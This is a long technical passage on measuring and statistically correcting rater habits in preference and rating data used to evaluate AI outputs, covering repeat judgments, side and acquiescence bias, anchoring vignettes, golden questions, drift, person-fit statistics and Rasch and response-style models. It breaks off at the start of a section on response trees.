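Asking a rater the same question twice measures noise, the part of their answers that doesn't persist. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people who had compared chatbot answers to their own questions judged 75 pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response 68.0 percent of the time. Agreement was 73.9 percent when they had first called one response much better and 58.6 percent when they had called it slightly better. Those two figures come from only 46 and 29 pairs, so the gap, about 1.4 standard errors,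 could be due to chance.

A short interval between repeats lets raters remember their earlier answers. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) repeated 30 pairs of paintings for each expert, with at least ten other pairs in between, and the experts agreed with themselves 78.3 to 93.3 percent of the time. These figures can't be compared directly with results from very different tasks, but a gap of days is safer. Thirty repeats are also few for judging individuals. At 80 percent agreement the standard error is about 7 points, so two raters have to differ by about 20 points before the difference is unlikely to be chance.

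The choice of pairs to repeat also matters, because almost any rater would look consistent on easy ones. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) put the same comparisons repeatedly to two small OpenAI models acting as judges. The models changed their verdicts in about 14 percent of trials on average, but the rate on the median question was only 4 percent for one judge and 6 percent for the other. Most of the instability came from a minority of questions, where the rate reached 56 percent. If a dataset has no repeats, similar prompts can substitute for them. Ghafouri and colleagues found that the median annotator in the PRISM preference dataset gave conflicting scores on over half of the pairs of similar prompts.

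Swapping the left and right responses shows whether a rater favours a side. Suppose that, over many similar pairs, a rater picks the left response 80 percent of the time when the better one is on the left and 40 percent of the time when it is on the right. The log-odds of picking left are 1.39 and −0.41. Their average, 0.49, is the rater's bias towards the left, and half their difference, 0.90, is the strength of the preference for the better response. Randomising the sides requires no extra judgments and stops a side habit from favouring any particular response. Showing the same pair both ways to the same person requires a second judgment but rules out the possibility that the better responses happened to fall on the left.

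### Questions in both directions

Asking in both directions shows how much of a rater's approval is acquiescence and how much is leniency. Let a_i be rater i's pull towards "yes" whatever the question, and leave the rater's position aside. The log-odds of a yes are then

"Is this safe?": a_i + b_i + q_j

"Is this harmful?": a_i − b_i − q_j.

Suppose two raters judge a response with q_j = 0. One is more lenient (a_i = 0.75, b_i = 1.25) and the other is more acquiescent (a_i = 1.25, b_i = 0.75). Both call the response safe 88 percent of the time, and more answers to that question would not distinguish them, because the probability depends on a_i and b_i only through their sum. Asked whether the response is harmful, the more lenient rater says yes 38 percent of the time and the more acquiescent one 62 percent. Adding the log-odds of a yes to the two questions gives 2a_i, and subtracting the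 log-odds for "harmful" from those for "safe" gives 2(b_i + q_j).

This assumes that "harmful" is the exact opposite of "safe" and that the tendency to say yes is equally strong for both questions. *Measuring single constructs by single items* describes such assumptions as improbable, but still treats questions in both directions as necessary for measuring indiscriminate agreement. With equal numbers of each, the habit cancels out in a rater's total score, but not in single answers. *A validation of the Japanese adaptation of the Big Five Inventory-2* tested a personality questionnaire balanced in this way, and a model of the individual answers fitted much better once it included a separate factor for acquiescence.

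Reversed questions also confuse people. *Psychological, psychiatric, and behavioral sciences measurement scales*, a set of guidelines, advises using them sparingly because they distinguish less well between respondents and can create a second factor that reflects only the wording. *Ineffectiveness of Reverse Wording of Questionnaire Items* advises against them altogether, partly because researchers then argue over whether the two factors are two real concepts. In a model of preferences, the same artefact would look like an extra dimension on which raters differ. Simple negations are the most likely to confuse, so "harmful" is a safer choice than "not safe".

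The same test works on language models. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, asked five models, all now superseded, legal classification questions in several wordings. A neutral version offered two options, such as "valid" and "void". Other versions asked only about the first option, in the form "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" or "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" Braun concludes that in English the models favoured "no" whether it meant agreement or disagreement with the statement. People, by contrast, are biased towards agreeing, by around 10 percent according to one estimate.

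The published counts suggest ordinary acquiescence, a habit of saying yes, in four of the five models. Without a yes-or-no habit, a model's shares of yes answers to the "agree" and "disagree" questions should add up to 100 percent. They add up to 98 percent for GPT-4o and to between 120 and 130 percent for the other four. Some of the excess may be confusion, since a model that overlooks the "dis" in "disagree" also says yes to both. The paper reaches a different conclusion because it compares the "no" answers to the "disagree" question with the number of times the models chose the second option in the neutral version, although "no" there means the first option. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that some models lean strongly towards yes and others strongly towards no, so developers have to measure the habit separately for each judge.

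### Responses that every camp rates alike

To tell leniency apart from a liking for the side that the responses take, we need responses with no leaning rather than two-way questions, because the term u_i v_j disappears when v_j is zero. Responses that probably have no leaning include a recipe with the wrong oven temperature, a sound explanation of how to change a tyre, and a translation that leaves out a sentence. A rater who scores all of these lower than other people do is probably severe.

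Pilot ratings alone can't identify neutral responses, because they also reflect how leniently each camp rates. Suppose there are two known viewpoints, and researchers ask people from each to rate a pool of candidate responses, then keep those with the same average rating in both camps. If one camp is a point more lenient than the other, neutral responses will show a one-point gap and be discarded. The responses kept will be ones that the lenient camp likes less than the other camp does. Someone therefore has to judge from the content which responses are neutral, and use the pilot as a check. Even then, the responses are neutral only between the viewpoints included in the pilot.

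Responses at the ends of the scale reveal little about a rater's habits, even when different groups of raters agree on them. If everyone gives a garbled answer the lowest score, severe and lenient raters look the same. When Zhao and colleagues chose paintings to anchor their scale, they took those the experts disagreed about least at scores of 2, 3 and 4, and left out 1 and 5. They wanted six paintings for each combination of painting category and aesthetic dimension, but sometimes found only three.

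### Anchoring vignettes

A vignette is a short description of a hypothetical case at a fixed level of the trait being rated. King and Wand (2007), in *Comparing Incomparable Survey Responses*, credit the technique to King, Murray, Salomon and Tandon. In a health survey, people rate their own mobility and then use the same scale to rate the mobility of several people, each described in a few sentences. To apply the idea to AI outputs, a developer could write three answers to a medical question: one with a serious error, one correct but incomplete, and one correct and complete.

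Raters score the three answers on the usual form. *Anchoring Vignettes* (2009), a guide to the method, recommends showing vignettes in random order, because people who see them from worst to best tend to put one in each category. The analyst then replaces each ordinary score with its place among the same rater's vignette scores. Three vignettes create seven possible places: below the lowest, level with any of the three, between two neighboring ones, or above the highest.

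| Rater | Scores for the three vignettes | Score for an ordinary response | Place from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 1, 2, 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Lenient | 2, 4, 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Gives two vignettes the same score | 2, 2, 4 | 2 | 2 to 4 |

The severe rater and the lenient rater both gave the response a 3, but the severe rater thought it was better than the middle vignette and the lenient rater thought it was worse. If a rater gives two vignettes the same score, the response's place among the vignettes may only be narrowed to a range. *Using Anchoring Vignettes to Adjust Self-Reported Personality*, which recoded five-point answers by their place relative to the vignettes, also describes people who ranked the vignettes in the wrong order. Well-spaced vignettes give the most information. *Correcting bias in self-rated quality of life* dropped the most severe of its candidate vignettes because that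 vignette had produced a floor effect in an earlier study.

The method assumes consistent scale use, meaning that a rater applies the same thresholds to the vignettes as to everything else, and a shared reading, meaning that all raters understand a vignette to describe the same level, apart from random error. *Reporting heterogeneity in the associations between personality and health problems* gives examples of how each assumption can fail. Conscientious people may hold their own health to a different standard from other people's, and people who have had an illness may see a description of it differently.

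The correction still helps if a rater's habit differs slightly between the vignettes and ordinary responses. If a rater is 1.0 point too lenient on ordinary responses and 0.8 on the vignettes, the correction reduces the error to 0.2. It makes the error worse only if the habit on the vignettes runs in the opposite direction or is more than twice as large. In one early test, Chinese respondents rated their own eyesight higher than Slovaks rated theirs, although an eye chart showed the reverse, and correcting with vignettes restored the right order. But *Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior amongst adults* reports that both assumptions failed in comparisons between eight countries in Africa and Asia, although respondents within some of those countries did understand the vignettes in the same way.

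The assumptions can also conflict. According to *Challenges and lessons learned from using anchoring vignettes*, more detail helps people interpret a vignette the same way, but it can also make the person described seem unlike them, and they may then use the scale differently for that person. Long vignettes also take time, so Hu, Lee and colleagues (2022) tried pictures instead in *Improving Anchoring Vignette Methodology in Health Surveys with Image Vignettes*.

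For people who rate AI outputs, consistent scale use should be the easier assumption to meet, because a vignette is a response like any other and raters don't have to compare themselves with a stranger. It is harder to assume that all raters read a vignette the same way. *Anchoring Vignettes* explains that the method fails for school tests because pupils' answers to a common question depend on their knowledge as well as on how they interpret it. Preferences raise the same difficulty. Raters who value brevity will mark down the complete answer about medicine because of taste, and the correction will treat their low scores as severity.

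Developers should also check that raters can tell the anchors apart. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026), language models rated answers already known to be right or wrong on a scale from 1 to 5. The right answers averaged 3.91 and the wrong ones 2.32, a gap of 1.59 points. When the judges had the answer key, the gap grew to 3.30. The researchers used the ratings made with the key to set their scale, but the judges rated the experimental answers without it. This separates the anchors more clearly, but it assumes that the judges use the scale the same way with and without the key.

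### What test questions measure

Annotation companies already mix special items into normal work, but usually to check effort. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes an annotator who judges properly with some probability and otherwise picks at random. A golden question is a comparison with a nearly certain answer. If attentive people get 98 percent of these questions right, an annotator who tries on only half of them will get about 74 percent right. In experiments on the recruitment site Prolific, golden questions revealed annotators' behaviour better than the usual attention checks.

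A golden question works because every attentive person gives the same answer, which also means it can't show how people use a scale. A severe rater, a lenient one and one who favors extreme scores will all pass. A vignette of middling quality can reveal these habits because attentive raters may score it 2 or 4, and neither score is wrong. Companies shouldn't pay bonuses for "correct" vignette scores, since raters would learn to adjust those scores without changing the rest of their work.

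Both kinds of item should look like ordinary work. Both can also penalise raters with minority tastes if the answer that looks certain depends on what the majority prefers. Golden questions carry this risk because Liu and colleagues select them with a reward model trained on earlier raters' preferences.

### The same experts with scores and with pairs

Zhao and colleagues had experts judge the same paintings in two formats, which lets us compare the habits each format brings out. Fifteen specialists in Chinese painting worked in three panels of five, one each for flower-and-bird, landscape and figure painting. Each panel judged its own 50 paintings on brush technique, colour, composition, artistic conception and overall quality. The experts first scored each painting from 1 to 5 on every dimension. After two days' rest, they compared 612 of the 1,225 possible pairs in their category, choosing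 painting A, painting B or a tie.

| | Ratings | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments collected | 3,750 | 45,900 |
| Expert-hours | about 7 | about 108 |
| Range of habits across experts | Means from 2.30 to 3.65; scores of 1 or 5 from 10% to 81% | Ties from 0% to 25.7%; A chosen from 52.8% to 70.0% |
| Agreement between experts' rankings (1 is perfect) | 0.697 | 0.795 |
| All five experts agree on a pair | 28.7% (inferred from the scores) | 42.4% |

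The ratings varied this widely even though the experts could consult reference paintings for each score level throughout the rating phase. Evidently, showing people what a 2 or a 4 looks like doesn't make them use the scale alike. Some of the spread may come from the paintings, since each panel rated a different set. But every set mixed good, medium and poor work, so the paintings alone can't easily explain a range from 10 to 81 percent.

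Comparing paintings in pairs removes leniency, and the experts agreed more when they did so. However, they always did the comparisons second, when they already knew the paintings. The experts also differed in how often they called ties, from never to nearly 800 times in 3,060 judgments. Those who called more ties agreed less with the consensus. Zhao and colleagues suspect that excessive ties hide real differences in quality, but frequent ties also provide less information for a ranking, whatever the reason for them.

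Comparing pairs took about fifteen times as long as scoring. One expert's comparisons gave a ranking that correlated at 0.860 with the full panel's comparisons, whereas three experts' scores correlated at 0.910 with the full panel's scores and took about a fifth of the time. This comparison favors the three experts, because they make up more than half of the panel they are measured against, but a developer with a fixed budget should consider hiring more raters before switching to pairs. Raters also don't need to compare every pair. When Zhao and colleagues simulated the task with a language model's choices, 612 of the 1,225 pairs gave a ranking that correlated at 0.986 with the ranking from all of them.

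### Profiling a rater before modelling

A short profile of each rater can show problems before anyone fits a model. It might include the mean score, the shares of end and middle categories, the tie rate, the share of choices for the left-hand response, the rates of yes answers when a question is asked in each direction, and the rater's agreement with their own earlier answers on repeated items. A rater may have been assigned unusually good or bad responses, so we should compare these figures with other raters' figures for the same responses.

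Suppose a rater scored 40 responses and used an end category 30 times. For each response, we take the share of other raters who chose an end category. These shares average 0.35 and add up to 14, which is the expected count. If the answers are independent, the standard deviation of the count is at most √(40 × 0.35 × 0.65), or about 3.0. The rater's count is (30 − 14)/3.0, or about 5.3 standard deviations above the expected count. The expected count is itself an estimate, and with only four other raters per response, allowing for its error lowers the figure to about 4.7, which is still far more than chance would explain.

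A fixed percentile cutoff is less informative. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish describe flagging raters below the 2.5th or above the 97.5th percentile on each index. This is a reasonable way to choose whom to retrain, but it flags 5 percent of raters on each index even when none of them has a habit.

The count of 30 shows that the rater is unusual, but it doesn't establish an extreme response style. If all 40 responses were about gun control, firm views on guns would be enough to produce mostly 1s and 7s. A response style should show up on any topic, so the next step is to repeat the count on unrelated topics. If the rater also gives 27 end scores in 40 on cooking and 28 in 40 on spreadsheets, where we expect 14 each time, a response style is the better explanation. If those counts are 13 and 15, the rater probably just has strong opinions about guns.

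The topics have to be ones on which people's opinions are uncorrelated. Gun control and abortion would be a poor choice in the United States, since a partisan may feel strongly about both. Even with good topics, some people may care a great deal about everything, and you can't distinguish them from people who tend to choose the ends of a scale by counting extreme answers.

### Habits that drift

All of this treats a rater's habits as fixed, but b_i may change as a person gets tired, bored or more experienced. If one system's outputs all come late in a session and the rater has become harsher by then, the system will look worse than it is. Randomizing the order of outputs turns most of this bias into noise. Repeating the same few anchors at the start, middle and end of a session measures the drift directly, but requires a few extra judgments.

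There is little direct evidence of drift within a session. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) reports on three students who labelled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language, over about two months. Their agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.92 in the first main batch to 0.60 in the seventh. The average length of their runs of identical labels also grew, from about 1.4 or 1.5 to between 1.7 and 1.9, which the researchers interpret as a sign of labelling without much attention. But the overall mix of labels would produce runs averaging about 1.6 even in random order, so a change in the mix could explain part of the growth.

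The gap between the students' labelling times, rather than faster work, explained the fall in agreement. Agreement was 0.98 on tweets that all three students labelled within a minute of each other and 0.65 on tweets they labelled more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues link the spread in timing to the pressures of the academic year. The near-perfect agreement on tweets labelled within a minute could also mean that the students sometimes sat together and talked.

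Hidden repeats can show the direction of a drift as well as its size. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators marked annoying sentences in research papers. Of 80 hidden repeats, one annotator gave 61 the same label as before and the other gave 67. One changed three labels to "annoying" and four from "annoying" to something else, so there was no sign of growing irritation. The other's rate of "annoying" labels for recent papers rose from 5.6 to 10.0 percent between two batches labelled on different days, but was flat within each batch. If the annotator's standards reset each day, that would explain the pattern better than fatigue.

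*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes that stressful working conditions shift raters' preferences, possibly in the same direction for many raters. Existing datasets can rarely be used to test this hypothesis because they leave out time on task, breaks and what the rater saw earlier. Recording this information would take almost no effort.

### The limits of person-fit statistics

A person-fit statistic measures how unlikely a rater's answers are under a fitted model. Suppose typical raters accept five responses with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. Accepting the first three and rejecting the last two has a probability of 0.26. Rejecting the first two and accepting the rest has a probability of 0.0002, and anyone who answers this way deserves a closer look. But as *Using Person Fit Statistics to Detect Outliers in Survey Research* explains, misfit can have many causes,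 from guessing to a different approach to the questions. A rater with a coherent viewpoint that the model does not represent will also fit badly.

Response styles can fit the model very well. Accepting all five responses has a probability of 0.007 under the figures above, but if the model gives each rater a leniency b_i, a large enough value makes five acceptances the most likely pattern. The acquiescent rater then looks like an ideal participant. An extreme response style can also go undetected when the model absorbs it into u_i.

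The choice of responses limits these statistics too. If typical raters accept each of the five responses with probability 0.5, every pattern is equally likely, so no rater's pattern can count as a misfit. *Practical Person-Fit Assessment with the Linear FA Model* reports a milder form of this problem in a dogmatism questionnaire whose items were mostly easy to agree with. Each statistic also has its own weaknesses. *Confidence in mathematics is confounded by responses to reverse-coded items* describes one statistic, U3, as good at detecting inattention but unreliable with few items.

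The popular l_z statistic standardises the log-probability of a person's answers. *Reducing Calibration Bias for Person Fit Assessment by Mixture Model Expansion* shows that this is equivalent to comparing the fitted model with random answering, so the statistic is less sensitive to other patterns, such as giving the same answer throughout. The paper proposes writing a separate model for each suspected habit and checking whether it explains a person's answers better than the ordinary model does. The analyst has to define the habit in advance, because a vaguely specified extra model may pick up whatever the ordinary model gets wrong.

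## Correcting severity and scale use in ratings

Statistical corrections for ratings range from subtracting a rater's average to fitting models that estimate several rating habits at once. Each correction removes a particular pattern from the scores, whether the pattern came from a habit or from an opinion. Models that correct for more patterns can remove the effects of more habits, but they can also remove more of the raters' real opinions.

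### Subtracting the average and dividing by the spread

Centring subtracts a rater's average score, r̄_i, from each of the rater's scores. Standardising then divides by the standard deviation of those scores, s_i, which gives a z-score:

z_ij = (r_ij − r̄_i) / s_i.

The table applies this to the earlier example of a rater who thinks five responses deserve 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6.

| Habit | Scores given | z-scores |
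|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | −1.41, −0.71, 0, 0.71, 1.41 |
| Leniency | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | −1.41, −0.71, 0, 0.71, 1.41 |
| Extreme response style | 1, 1, 4, 7, 7 | −1.12, −1.12, 0, 1.12, 1.12 |
| Midpoint response style | 3, 4, 4, 4, 5 | −1.58, 0, 0, 0, 1.58 |

Z-scoring removes leniency and gives all four rows the same spread. It can't restore distinctions that a rater never recorded, so the extreme rater's two worst responses remain tied. It also erases real differences in how much people care. Someone who sincerely thinks the five responses deserve 1, 2.5, 4, 5.5 and 7 gets the same z-scores as the rater in the top row.

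Subtracting one constant from an annotator's scores and dividing by another can correct only linear differences in scale use. *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (2018) allows each reviewer's scores to be any increasing function of quality. Replacing scores with percentiles can handle nonlinear scales. *ReasonEdit* (2026) did this with 1-to-5 scores for critiques of edited images because the scores were too far from a normal distribution for z-scores to be suitable. If one annotator gives a 5 to 60 percent of critiques, the middle of that group is the 70th percentile, which is 0.52 standard deviations above the mean on a normal curve. If another gives a 5 to only 10 percent, the middle is the 95th percentile, or 1.64 standard deviations above the mean, so a 5 from the second annotator counts for much more.

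Centring or standardising each annotator's scores assumes that all annotators judged equally good batches. Small batches rarely are equally good, so these methods can wrongly lower the scores of an annotator who simply saw better critiques. *Calibration with Privacy in Peer Review* (2022) simulates a conference at which each reviewer scores three papers and the organisers standardise those three scores. If paper quality has a standard deviation of one point, the average quality of three random papers has a standard deviation of 0.58. Centring removes a reviewer's leniency but adds an error of roughly that size, so it helps only if reviewers differ in leniency by more than that.

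Differences between prompts cause a similar problem. *ELQA* (2022) had raters score five answers to each question about English, then computed z-scores across all the answers each rater scored. The paper points out that this ignores which answers belong to the same question. The best of five weak answers can therefore get a negative z-score. Centring scores within each question would fix this, but the scores would then show only how the five answers compare with each other.

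Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, tested standardisation on nearly 140,000 ratings of translated passages. Professional translators marked errors as minor or major, and a formula turned the marks into scores. The researchers drew many simulated studies from the ratings and checked how often a repeated study ranked the translation systems in the same order. They recommend having the same rater judge every system's translation of a document, and dividing the work equally among raters. They recommend standardising with z-scores only weakly, because it helped most in studies that didn't follow these two practices. When a lenient rater judges every system's output, all the systems' scores rise alike, so there is little to correct.

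They also tried giving more weight to raters who marked more errors, hypothesizing that experts seldom mark false errors but often miss real ones. If so, a severe rater may just be thorough, and a correction that gives every rater the same average discards some of the best evidence.

One can also standardise the ratings of whole groups. Fischer and Milfont (2010), in *Standardization in psychological research*, classify corrections by whether they adjust the mean, the standard deviation or both, and by whether they calculate these for a person, a group or a culture. They mention that Japanese respondents often choose the middle of a scale, so a survey may find Japanese and American workers equally committed to their employers even though their behaviour suggests that the Japanese workers are more committed. Subtracting each country's average wouldn't reveal this difference, because it makes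 the two averages equal whether or not the workers differ. Fischer and Milfont stress that there is no objective indicator of anyone's true level on such a scale.

### The many-facet Rasch model

The many-facet Rasch model estimates leniency by comparing raters on the responses they share, instead of relying on each rater's overall average. Examiners use it to adjust marks for the severity of the marker. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies it to scores for summaries. With leniency in place of severity, and for a single criterion, the formula is

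log[P(r_ij = k + 1) / P(r_ij = k)] = q_j + b_i − τ_k.

The left side is the log-odds that the rater chooses the higher of two neighbouring categories. The two are equally likely when q_j + b_i equals τ_k, the threshold between them. If raters score several criteria, the model also subtracts a term for how hard it is to do well on the criterion being scored.

Suppose Ana and Ben each score 100 responses and both average 4, but on the 20 responses they share, Ana averages 5 and Ben averages 4. Centring each annotator's scores on their mean doesn't correct for this difference, because their overall means are equal. The Rasch model uses the shared responses to estimate that Ana is more lenient and that her other 80 responses were worse than Ben's. It also doesn't assume that the steps of the scale are equal, so moving from 6 to 7 can require a bigger improvement than moving from 3 to 4.

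Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026), in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, note that the standard many-facet Rasch model assumes that all raters are equally consistent, that every criterion separates good work from bad equally well, and that a rater is equally severe with every subject. It also assumes that the order in which work is rated has no effect, although raters may compare each piece with the one before it. Their own model relaxes all of these assumptions.

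Researchers in the Rasch tradition would be slower to add terms. According to *Rating the Raters* (2026), which applies the Rasch model to hate-speech ratings, they treat poor fit as information about the items, the raters or the concept the ratings are meant to measure, rather than as a reason to change the model. This approach is useful for preference data because a more flexible model may hide the misfit of a rater with an unusual viewpoint.

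The basic model can only shift a rater's whole distribution of scores up or down. It can't represent a rater who gives too many 1s and too many 7s, and it can't distinguish severity from a dislike of most of the batch.

### Separate thresholds for each rater

To represent how raters use the scale, we can replace the common threshold τ_k with τ_ik, a threshold for each rater:

log[P(r_ij = k + 1) / P(r_ij = k)] = q_j + b_i − τ_ik.

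A model that gives each rater both a leniency term and their own thresholds needs a constraint, because lowering all of a rater's thresholds by one logit has the same effect as raising the rater's leniency by one logit. *Psychometric modeling as a tool to investigate heterogeneous response scale use* (Henninger, 2019) solves the equivalent problem for questionnaires by requiring each person's threshold shifts to sum to zero. The shifts then describe only how a person spaces the response categories, and a separate term describes the person's overall level.

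This example shows how the thresholds affect rating probabilities for a response with q_j = 0 and a rater with b_i = 0 on a scale from 1 to 5. Category 1 has a weight of 1, and each later category's weight is the previous category's weight times e to the power of minus the threshold between the two categories. Thresholds of −3, −1, 1 and 3 give weights of 1, e³, e⁴, e³ and 1, or about 1, 20, 55, 20 and 1. Dividing each weight by the total, about 97, gives the probabilities in the top row of the table.

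| Thresholds | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Standard deviation of thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3, −1, 1, 3 | 1% | 21% | 56% | 21% | 1% | 2.2 |
| −1, −0.5, 0.5, 1 | 8% | 23% | 38% | 23% | 8% | 0.8 |
| 1, 0.5, −0.5, −1 | 34% | 12% | 8% | 12% | 34% | 0.8 |
| 3, 1, −1, −3 | 47% | 2% | 1% | 2% | 47% | 2.2 |

The distance between two neighbouring thresholds is the width of the category between them, as Meiser, Ulitzsch and Henninger (2026) explain in *Accounting for response styles in rating data using IRT and IRTree models*. A wide middle category receives many responses, so widely spaced thresholds mean a habit of choosing central categories, provided that the thresholds are in ascending order. When they are in descending order, as in the bottom two rows, the categories between the ends are never the most likely choice.

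Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish give conflicting accounts of how the spread of a rater's thresholds relates to centrality, the tendency to avoid the ends of the scale. They write that central raters have thresholds that lie close together, but also that a large standard deviation of the thresholds indicates centrality. The calculation supports the second claim when the thresholds are in order. When they are reversed, the standard deviation fails to separate central raters from extreme ones, because the most central and the most extreme rater in the table both have a standard deviation of 2.2. Subtracting the lowest category's threshold from the highest category's does separate them, giving 6 for the central rater and −6 for the extreme one.

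Separate thresholds for each rater also require more data. A seven-point scale has six thresholds, five of them free after the constraint, and the model can estimate them well only for categories that the rater uses fairly often. The thresholds can also capture a rater's opinions rather than their scale use. If someone loves half of the responses and hates the other half while most raters find them all average, the model can fit the resulting 1s and 5s with reversed thresholds.

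### The OpenAI summaries reanalysed

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish used rater-specific thresholds to reanalyse OpenAI's summarisation data. The reanalysis covers 6,312 ratings by 15 raters of summaries from 19 sources. The sources were 17 versions of language models, human writers, and a baseline that copies the article's first three sentences. Raters scored coherence, factual accuracy, coverage and overall quality from 1 to 7.

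Raters agreed only moderately on the 371 summaries that at least two people scored. Agreement ranged from 0.31 for coherence to 0.50 for factual accuracy, on a scale where 0 is chance, 1 is perfect, and large disagreements count more. These figures are low partly because raters gave so many 7s. On factual accuracy, two raters gave exactly the same score 68.5 percent of the time, but chance alone produces a lot of agreement when nearly everyone gives high scores.

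Rater 10 was severe and seemed to cluster scores in the middle. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish infer this clustering from the very large standard deviation of the rater's thresholds for many of the sources. Reversed thresholds can also produce a large standard deviation, so the rater's score distribution is a useful check. It lacked the pile of 7s that most raters had, which fits clustering in the middle better than a habit of giving extreme scores. Some of the threshold estimates came from few ratings, so they may be noisy.

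The correction changed the ranking of the language models. By raw averages, T5, with 11 billion parameters, came first. A 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on human-written news summaries came second, and a model of the same size trained with human feedback came third. Under a partial credit model, which has thresholds but no rater terms, the human-feedback model rose to second. With severity and rater thresholds included, that model and a smaller human-feedback model of 1.3 billion parameters outranked every other model and the human-written summaries. T5 and the news-trained model came next. Models not trained in summarisation stayed near the bottom in all three rankings.

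Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that raw scores misrepresent the models because lenient raters made some look strong and harsh or central raters made others look weak. They found that the raters who scored the leading human-feedback model, including Rater 10, were severe. But most raters scored every source's summary of an article, so a severe rater lowers all the averages by a similar amount, and severity alone shouldn't change the ranking much.

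Another possible explanation is how they fitted the models. The data couldn't support a term for the summary source, and they fitted a separate model to each source. Each model estimates the raters' leniency separately, which creates the same problem as batches with no raters in common. The 19 sets of quality estimates are comparable only if something gives them a common zero, and the paper doesn't explain what does. A single model of all the sources, with each rater's leniency held constant across them, would provide a common zero.

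Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call their results a proof of concept. The reanalysis shows that conclusions about AI systems can depend on how the analysis handles raters, but not that the corrected order is right, since there was no outside measure of quality to compare it with.

### A single number for scale use

Psychologists developed most of the richer models for questionnaires, in which one person responds to many statements. In those models, the person's attitude takes the place of b_i, and the ease of agreeing with a statement takes the place of q_j. The same formulas apply to ratings, but a survey researcher wants to keep the person's term, whereas a developer measuring the quality of responses wants to remove it.

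Tutz, Schauberger and Berger (2018), in *Response Styles in the Partial Credit Model*, replace the separate thresholds with a single style parameter, γ_i. If C is the number of categories, their model becomes

log[P(r_ij = k + 1) / P(r_ij = k)] = q_j + b_i − τ_k − (k − C/2)γ_i.

On a five-point scale, the model moves the four thresholds by −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 times γ_i, so every gap between neighbouring thresholds grows by γ_i. A positive γ_i indicates a midpoint style, and a negative γ_i indicates an extreme one. If the common thresholds are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, different raters would score a response at zero as follows.

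| γ_i | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 21% | 56% | 21% | 1% |
| 0 | 5% | 24% | 40% | 24% | 5% |
| −1 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| −2 | 39% | 9% | 5% | 9% | 39% |

This requires one extra number per rater, which makes it practical for people who have rated only a few dozen responses. However, the model assumes that someone who is drawn to 5s is equally drawn to 1s, apart from the effect of leniency.

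Tutz and colleagues applied the model to 2,535 Germans who rated their confidence in eight public institutions on a seven-point scale. The style parameter had a standard deviation of 0.50, enough to noticeably change the shape of people's answers. Its correlation with confidence was only 0.06, so correcting for style in a case like this removes little of the attitude being measured.

A less reassuring result came from a questionnaire that asked people how often they had various emotional complaints, from "never" to "almost every day". The estimated variances and covariance imply a correlation of about 0.37 between the style parameter and emotional reactivity, so people with more complaints tended towards the middle of the scale. This may be a habit, but calm people may also choose the end category "never" because it is true. Ratings of AI outputs have the same ambiguity when a response contains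 no errors, because the top score for accuracy is then correct.

### Extreme and midpoint styles as separate dimensions

Some people like both the ends and the middle of a scale and avoid everything in between. One style parameter can't describe them, because it trades the ends against the middle. The multidimensional nominal response model can, because it gives each habit a dimension of its own. On a five-point scale with categories numbered from 0 to 4, the probability of choosing category k is proportional to

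exp[k(q_j + b_i) + X_k x_i + M_k m_i + d_k].

Here x_i is the rater's extreme style, m_i is the rater's midpoint style, and d_k is a constant for each category that replaces the thresholds. The analyst fixes the weights X_k and M_k in advance. In the simplest scheme, X is (1, 0, 0, 0, 1) and M is (0, 0, 1, 0, 0). If a rater with no response style would use the five categories 5, 24, 40, 24 and 5 percent of the time for a given response, a rater with x_i = 2 and m_i = 1 would use them 17, 10, 46, 10 and 17 percent of the time. No value of γ_i can turn the first distribution into the second.

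*Validity of Three IRT Models* describes such a model with one content dimension and two style dimensions. *A flexible full-information approach to the modeling of response styles* also lets the definition of a style differ between items, which would help if a form mixed five-point and seven-point questions.

Meiser and colleagues fitted the two style dimensions to answers from 477 people about how well they monitor their own thinking. Including the styles improved the fit. The styles correlated strongly and negatively with each other but only weakly with the traits. The correction moved trait estimates towards the average for people with a strong extreme style and away from it for people with a strong midpoint style. Both changes are desirable if these response habits are real, but moving the estimate towards the average is an error for someone who sincerely holds strong views and answers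 accordingly.

A better fit also doesn't guarantee that the correction changes the estimates much. Henninger reports a comparison of models on personality data from 11,724 people. The Bayesian information criterion, which weighs fit against the number of parameters and is lower for better models, fell from 1,763,381 without response styles to 1,708,250 with predefined styles, and to 1,695,248 when items could also differ in how strongly the styles affected them. However, *Multidimensional Modeling of Traits and Response Styles* found that adding an extreme-style dimension improved the fit but made little or no difference to people's estimated traits.

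The same research found that acquiescence was strongly related to several personality traits, so removing it may remove part of what the questionnaire measures. The choice of weights makes this worse, because nobody knows exactly how acquiescence affects the higher categories. Some models use (0, 0, 0, 1, 1) and others (0, 0, 0, 1, 2). When Henninger and a colleague estimated the last weight from the data, they got 1.4. The closer the weights are to rising steadily across all the categories, the harder it is to distinguish acquiescence from leniency or real approval.

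### Response trees

A response tree breaks a rating into several yes-or-no decisions. On a four-point scale, the rater first decides between the lower half (1 or 2) and the upper half (3 or 4), and then whether to use the end category of that half. In the simplest version, the response's quality and the rater's leniency determine the half, and the rater's extreme style determines the rest:

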